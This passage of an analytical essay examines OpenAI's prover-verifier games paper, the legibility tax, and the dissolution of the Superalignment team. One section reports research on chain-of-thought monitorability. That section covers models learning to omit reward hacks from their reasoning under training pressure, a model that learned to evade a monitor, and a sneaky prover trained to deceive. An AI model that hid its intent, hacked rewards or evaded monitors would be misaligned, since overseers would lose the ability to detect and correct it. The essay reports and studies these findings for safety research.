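The legibility tax was thus larger in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game than in OpenAI's, though their version was only a loose replication with small models. Kim and Lee also suggest that the lack of private reasoning may have contributed to the tax. Letting the ordinary prover think before writing its solution could test this, but they leave that experiment for future work.

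A translator that copies the solver's final answer will be about as accurate as the solver, so the 56.9% is less impressive than it looks. Legibility is what matters, and Kim and Lee did not test it with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a person could spot a mistake.

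Translation also has a tax by Leike's measure. It avoids the loss of accuracy but takes extra computing power, because a second model of the same size has to write a second text. If the translation is about as long as the original, the tax is roughly 100%. That is close to the estimate for two attempts by the ordinary prover, but translation doesn't depend on a retry happening to succeed.

A translation also does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if all the reasoning is new. This is fine for checking an answer, because a proof's validity does not depend on how anyone found it, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted to know what the solver was trying to do.

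### Why not train the chain of thought?

Kirchner and colleagues had another reason to prefer translation. They warned that any training pressure on the chain of thought might make a model better at hiding its intent. If a model writes down its plan to cheat on a task and training penalises the written plan, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. In the 2024 experiments the chain of thought and the solution were the same text, so the warning applies to checkability training itself.

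Researchers have since studied this problem mostly as monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, in this case by reading a model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this reasoning is a valuable but possibly fragile way to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect monitorability.

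In 2025 the reasoning of leading models was still easy to read. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had an AI model rate the chains of thought behind correct answers to hard questions. All five models they tested scored at least 97% for being easy to follow and at least 95% for including the necessary steps. Training for correct answers evidently doesn't have to produce gibberish, as it did in the 2024 baseline, although developers may have taken other measures to keep the text readable. Emmons and colleagues also point out that the ratings are weak evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

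Some direct evidence now supports the warning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

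A little pressure may do much less harm. OpenAI once accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring.

The kind of pressure also seems to matter. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. If this holds up in larger models, the 2024 warning against *any* pressure was too broad, though it still applies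 to rewards for reasoning that merely looks good to a checker.

However, leaving the chain of thought alone may not keep it informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make them better at controlling what they write. Wang and colleagues treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

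The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

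The case for translation is stronger if models increasingly solve hard problems without written steps, because people will need a separate justification to check the answers. A prover-verifier game could help train a model to write one. But a translator can't report a motive that the solver never wrote down, so overseers would need another method to learn a model's intentions.

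## The paper as work of a dissolved team

Kirchner and colleagues ended their paper with ideas for further research, including problems without known answers, longer exchanges between prover and verifier, and larger studies with people. By the time they published it, OpenAI had dissolved the team that did the work.

### The Superalignment plan

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To align that first system, they would:

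1. Train it with scalable oversight, and study how its behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. Search automatically for problems in its behaviour and its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that their methods catch them.

The prover-verifier game belongs to the first step. The sneaky prover also resembles the third, since researchers deliberately trained it to deceive.

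OpenAI backed the plan with "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

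OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating them more thoroughly into its research projects, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). John Schulman, another cofounder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024).

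### The missing computing power

Leike also complained that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

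Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, stopped directing its work after that. Another source said the shortage began in the team's first days. The report seems credible because the sources, though anonymous, agreed on the main point and Leike had publicly made a similar complaint.

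It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the rest in the final year. On the last interpretation, OpenAI could still have been on schedule when it closed the team. The announcement also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute to this.

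In August 2024, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, according to TIME's *Jan Leike*. This could involve more computing power than the original promise, which covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But "safety efforts" could include making ChatGPT safer, and the 2023 announcement had described the new team's work as an addition to that. OpenAI could therefore keep the second promise while devoting very little computing power to making superintelligence safe.

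### Dating the experiments

The paper's first page credits the project to the "Superalignment Games team" and notes that Edwards, Leike and Burda did the work while at OpenAI. In the appendix, the prompt for the provers gives the current date as 5 February 2024. The reference list gives access dates of 20 May for Leike's post on alignment taxes, three days after he resigned, and 29 May for a Wikipedia article. It also includes papers that came out in June. The experiments therefore probably began before the team was dissolved, and the writing continued for weeks afterward.

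It is less clear when they finished the experiments. The date in a prompt may not match the date it was used, since researchers can reuse the same prompt for months. The pilot study with human reviewers took a month, and the main study came later. Kirchner described the paper as "fresh research that we just wrapped up" in an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024). Some of the human testing may therefore have taken place after OpenAI dissolved the team.

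If the February date is roughly right, at least part of the project took place while the team was short of computing power. But Kirchner and colleagues don't blame the shortage for any of the paper's gaps, such as tuning the training data for only one size of verifier, and they had enough computing power to run several rounds of training with verifiers of very different sizes.

Other projects outlived the team. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, about a method for finding interpretable features inside a model, came out in June 2024. Its acknowledgements thank Leike and Sutskever for leading the Superalignment team, and David Farhi for supporting the work after they left. McAleese and colleagues also thank Leike and Sutskever in their paper on critics, for "their vision of superalignment".

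### A continuing plan, or what was left of one?

Coverage of the paper left out most of this. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the Superalignment team, although it said the method was relevant to aligning future superintelligent systems. VentureBeat wrote about making AI more trustworthy for users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researchers pit two AI models against each other* (2024) called the work a way to improve "explainability", a term that Kirchner and colleagues distinguish from legibility. In their sense, an explanation describes how the model reasoned, which a legible solution need not do.

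People who did connect the paper with the team's history disagreed about what it meant. Kirchner told Wired that the work was "part of the long-term safety research plan". There is a good case for this, since the game fits the 2023 plan and builds on the team's earlier research. In December 2023, Kirchner, Chen, Leike and others published experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The 2024 paper again uses a weak model in place of a person. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using the sneaky prover to produce subtly flawed solutions for training critics, which would connect the game to OpenAI's work on critiques.

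OpenAI also published and promoted the paper. Chen told VentureBeat that the method "has potential to align future models that are more intelligent than humans". Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher and a critic of the company, said that some former team members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). If the people and projects carried on, the team's dissolution may have been only a reorganisation.

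Some press coverage instead called the paper the team's final work. It came out after the papers on autoencoders and critics, though that doesn't prove it was the last. The better argument for this view is that many of the people needed to carry out the research plan were leaving, and a company can publish finished experiments without intending to fund more. By late August, Kirchner had left OpenAI, as had Schulman, who was supposed to lead the work after Leike. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. At least four of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on self-critiquing models had also left.

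Salib (2024), a law professor, drew a broader conclusion from the dissolution two months before the paper came out. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib argued that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to work on alignment, so people who believed the risks were serious would leave only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety work. Salib also doubted that the team had become unnecessary, because Leike and Sutskever could then easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

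Salib's argument depends too much on OpenAI being the best place to work. Leike left for Anthropic, a competitor, and continued similar research there. That suggests Leike thought the work would go better elsewhere, which reflects badly on OpenAI but doesn't show that it had given up on safety. Salib also doesn't consider OpenAI's own explanation, that it was spreading the work across other teams. Still, Salib is right that ten months was a very short time for a team with a four-year goal.

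### The governance objection

Kokotajlo and a source Wired did not name raised a different objection when the paper came out. They thought new safety research did not change how OpenAI was governed. This could be true regardless of whether the research was good or the plan was continuing.

Researchers can measure the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legible solutions. Someone still has to decide whether to release that model or a more accurate one that nobody can follow, and competition favours the more accurate one. A method for making solutions legible doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in that decision.

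In May 2024, OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These changes give safety more attention at the top of the company, but a committee that makes recommendations may not have the power to stop a release.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. The prover-verifier paper is weak evidence against a general ban on such research, because it discusses superhuman models and models that hide their intentions. But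 a paper about grade-school mathematics was unlikely to embarrass OpenAI or affect its lobbying, so it doesn't test Kokotajlo's claim well.

### Where the work went

After leaving OpenAI, Leike called techniques like prover-verifier games promising and hoped to see this one tried "on harder tasks and with stronger models", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *The Need for Prover-Verifier Games for LLMs*. Leike's team at Anthropic studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, which was Superalignment's central goal. The team also works on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization.

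Kirchner also joined Anthropic. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* lists his work on auditing language models for hidden objectives, which resembles the third step of the 2023 plan. Edwards and Burda had left OpenAI too, so at least four of the paper's six authors were gone by the end of August 2024. The paper does not mark Chen or McAleese as having left.

Alignment research also continued at OpenAI. The company's 2026 study of chain-of-thought monitorability deals with a risk that Kirchner and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI publishes technical updates on its *Alignment Research Blog*, such as a method for finding useful conversations to include in safety evaluations. The blog also carries an essay by Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

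OpenAI kept working on alignment after it dissolved the team, but it spread people across other teams instead of keeping a single group with its own leaders and a public deadline. It later did something similar with a smaller "mission alignment" team, which was not a replacement for Superalignment. Altman announced who would lead that team in September 2024, and its role was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI later disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

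Kirchner's description of the paper as part of a long-term plan therefore fits the research agenda, much of which moved to Anthropic with the people who had worked on it, better than it fits the prover-verifier game itself. Kim and Lee tested their method for reducing the legibility tax on small open models, so Leike's hope for harder tasks and stronger models remains largely unmet.

### Did the method reach OpenAI's products?

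The case for continuity would be stronger if OpenAI had used the game to train its later models. One candidate is o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, which works through a problem in a chain of thought before writing a separate answer for the user. Kirchner and colleagues had recommended this separation, but developers had other reasons to let a model think before answering, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

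The other candidate is the "universal verifier" that journalists wrote about in 2025. They described it as a language model that checked and graded another model's answers using various sources. Some people thought it explained how an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so no simple program could check them, and a general-purpose grader seemed a plausible way to train it. Akkus, in *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, doubted this and argued that teaching models to estimate their own uncertainty was more important.

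Even if the reports were right, a universal verifier would differ from the paper's verifier, which was deliberately weak and meant to promote legibility. The reported system could look things up and was meant to improve performance on tasks where answers are hard to check. In both cases one model scores another's work, but that is also true of ordinary RLHF, which is much older.

No public document appears to connect the paper to o1 or to the universal verifier, so any claim that it influenced them is conjecture.
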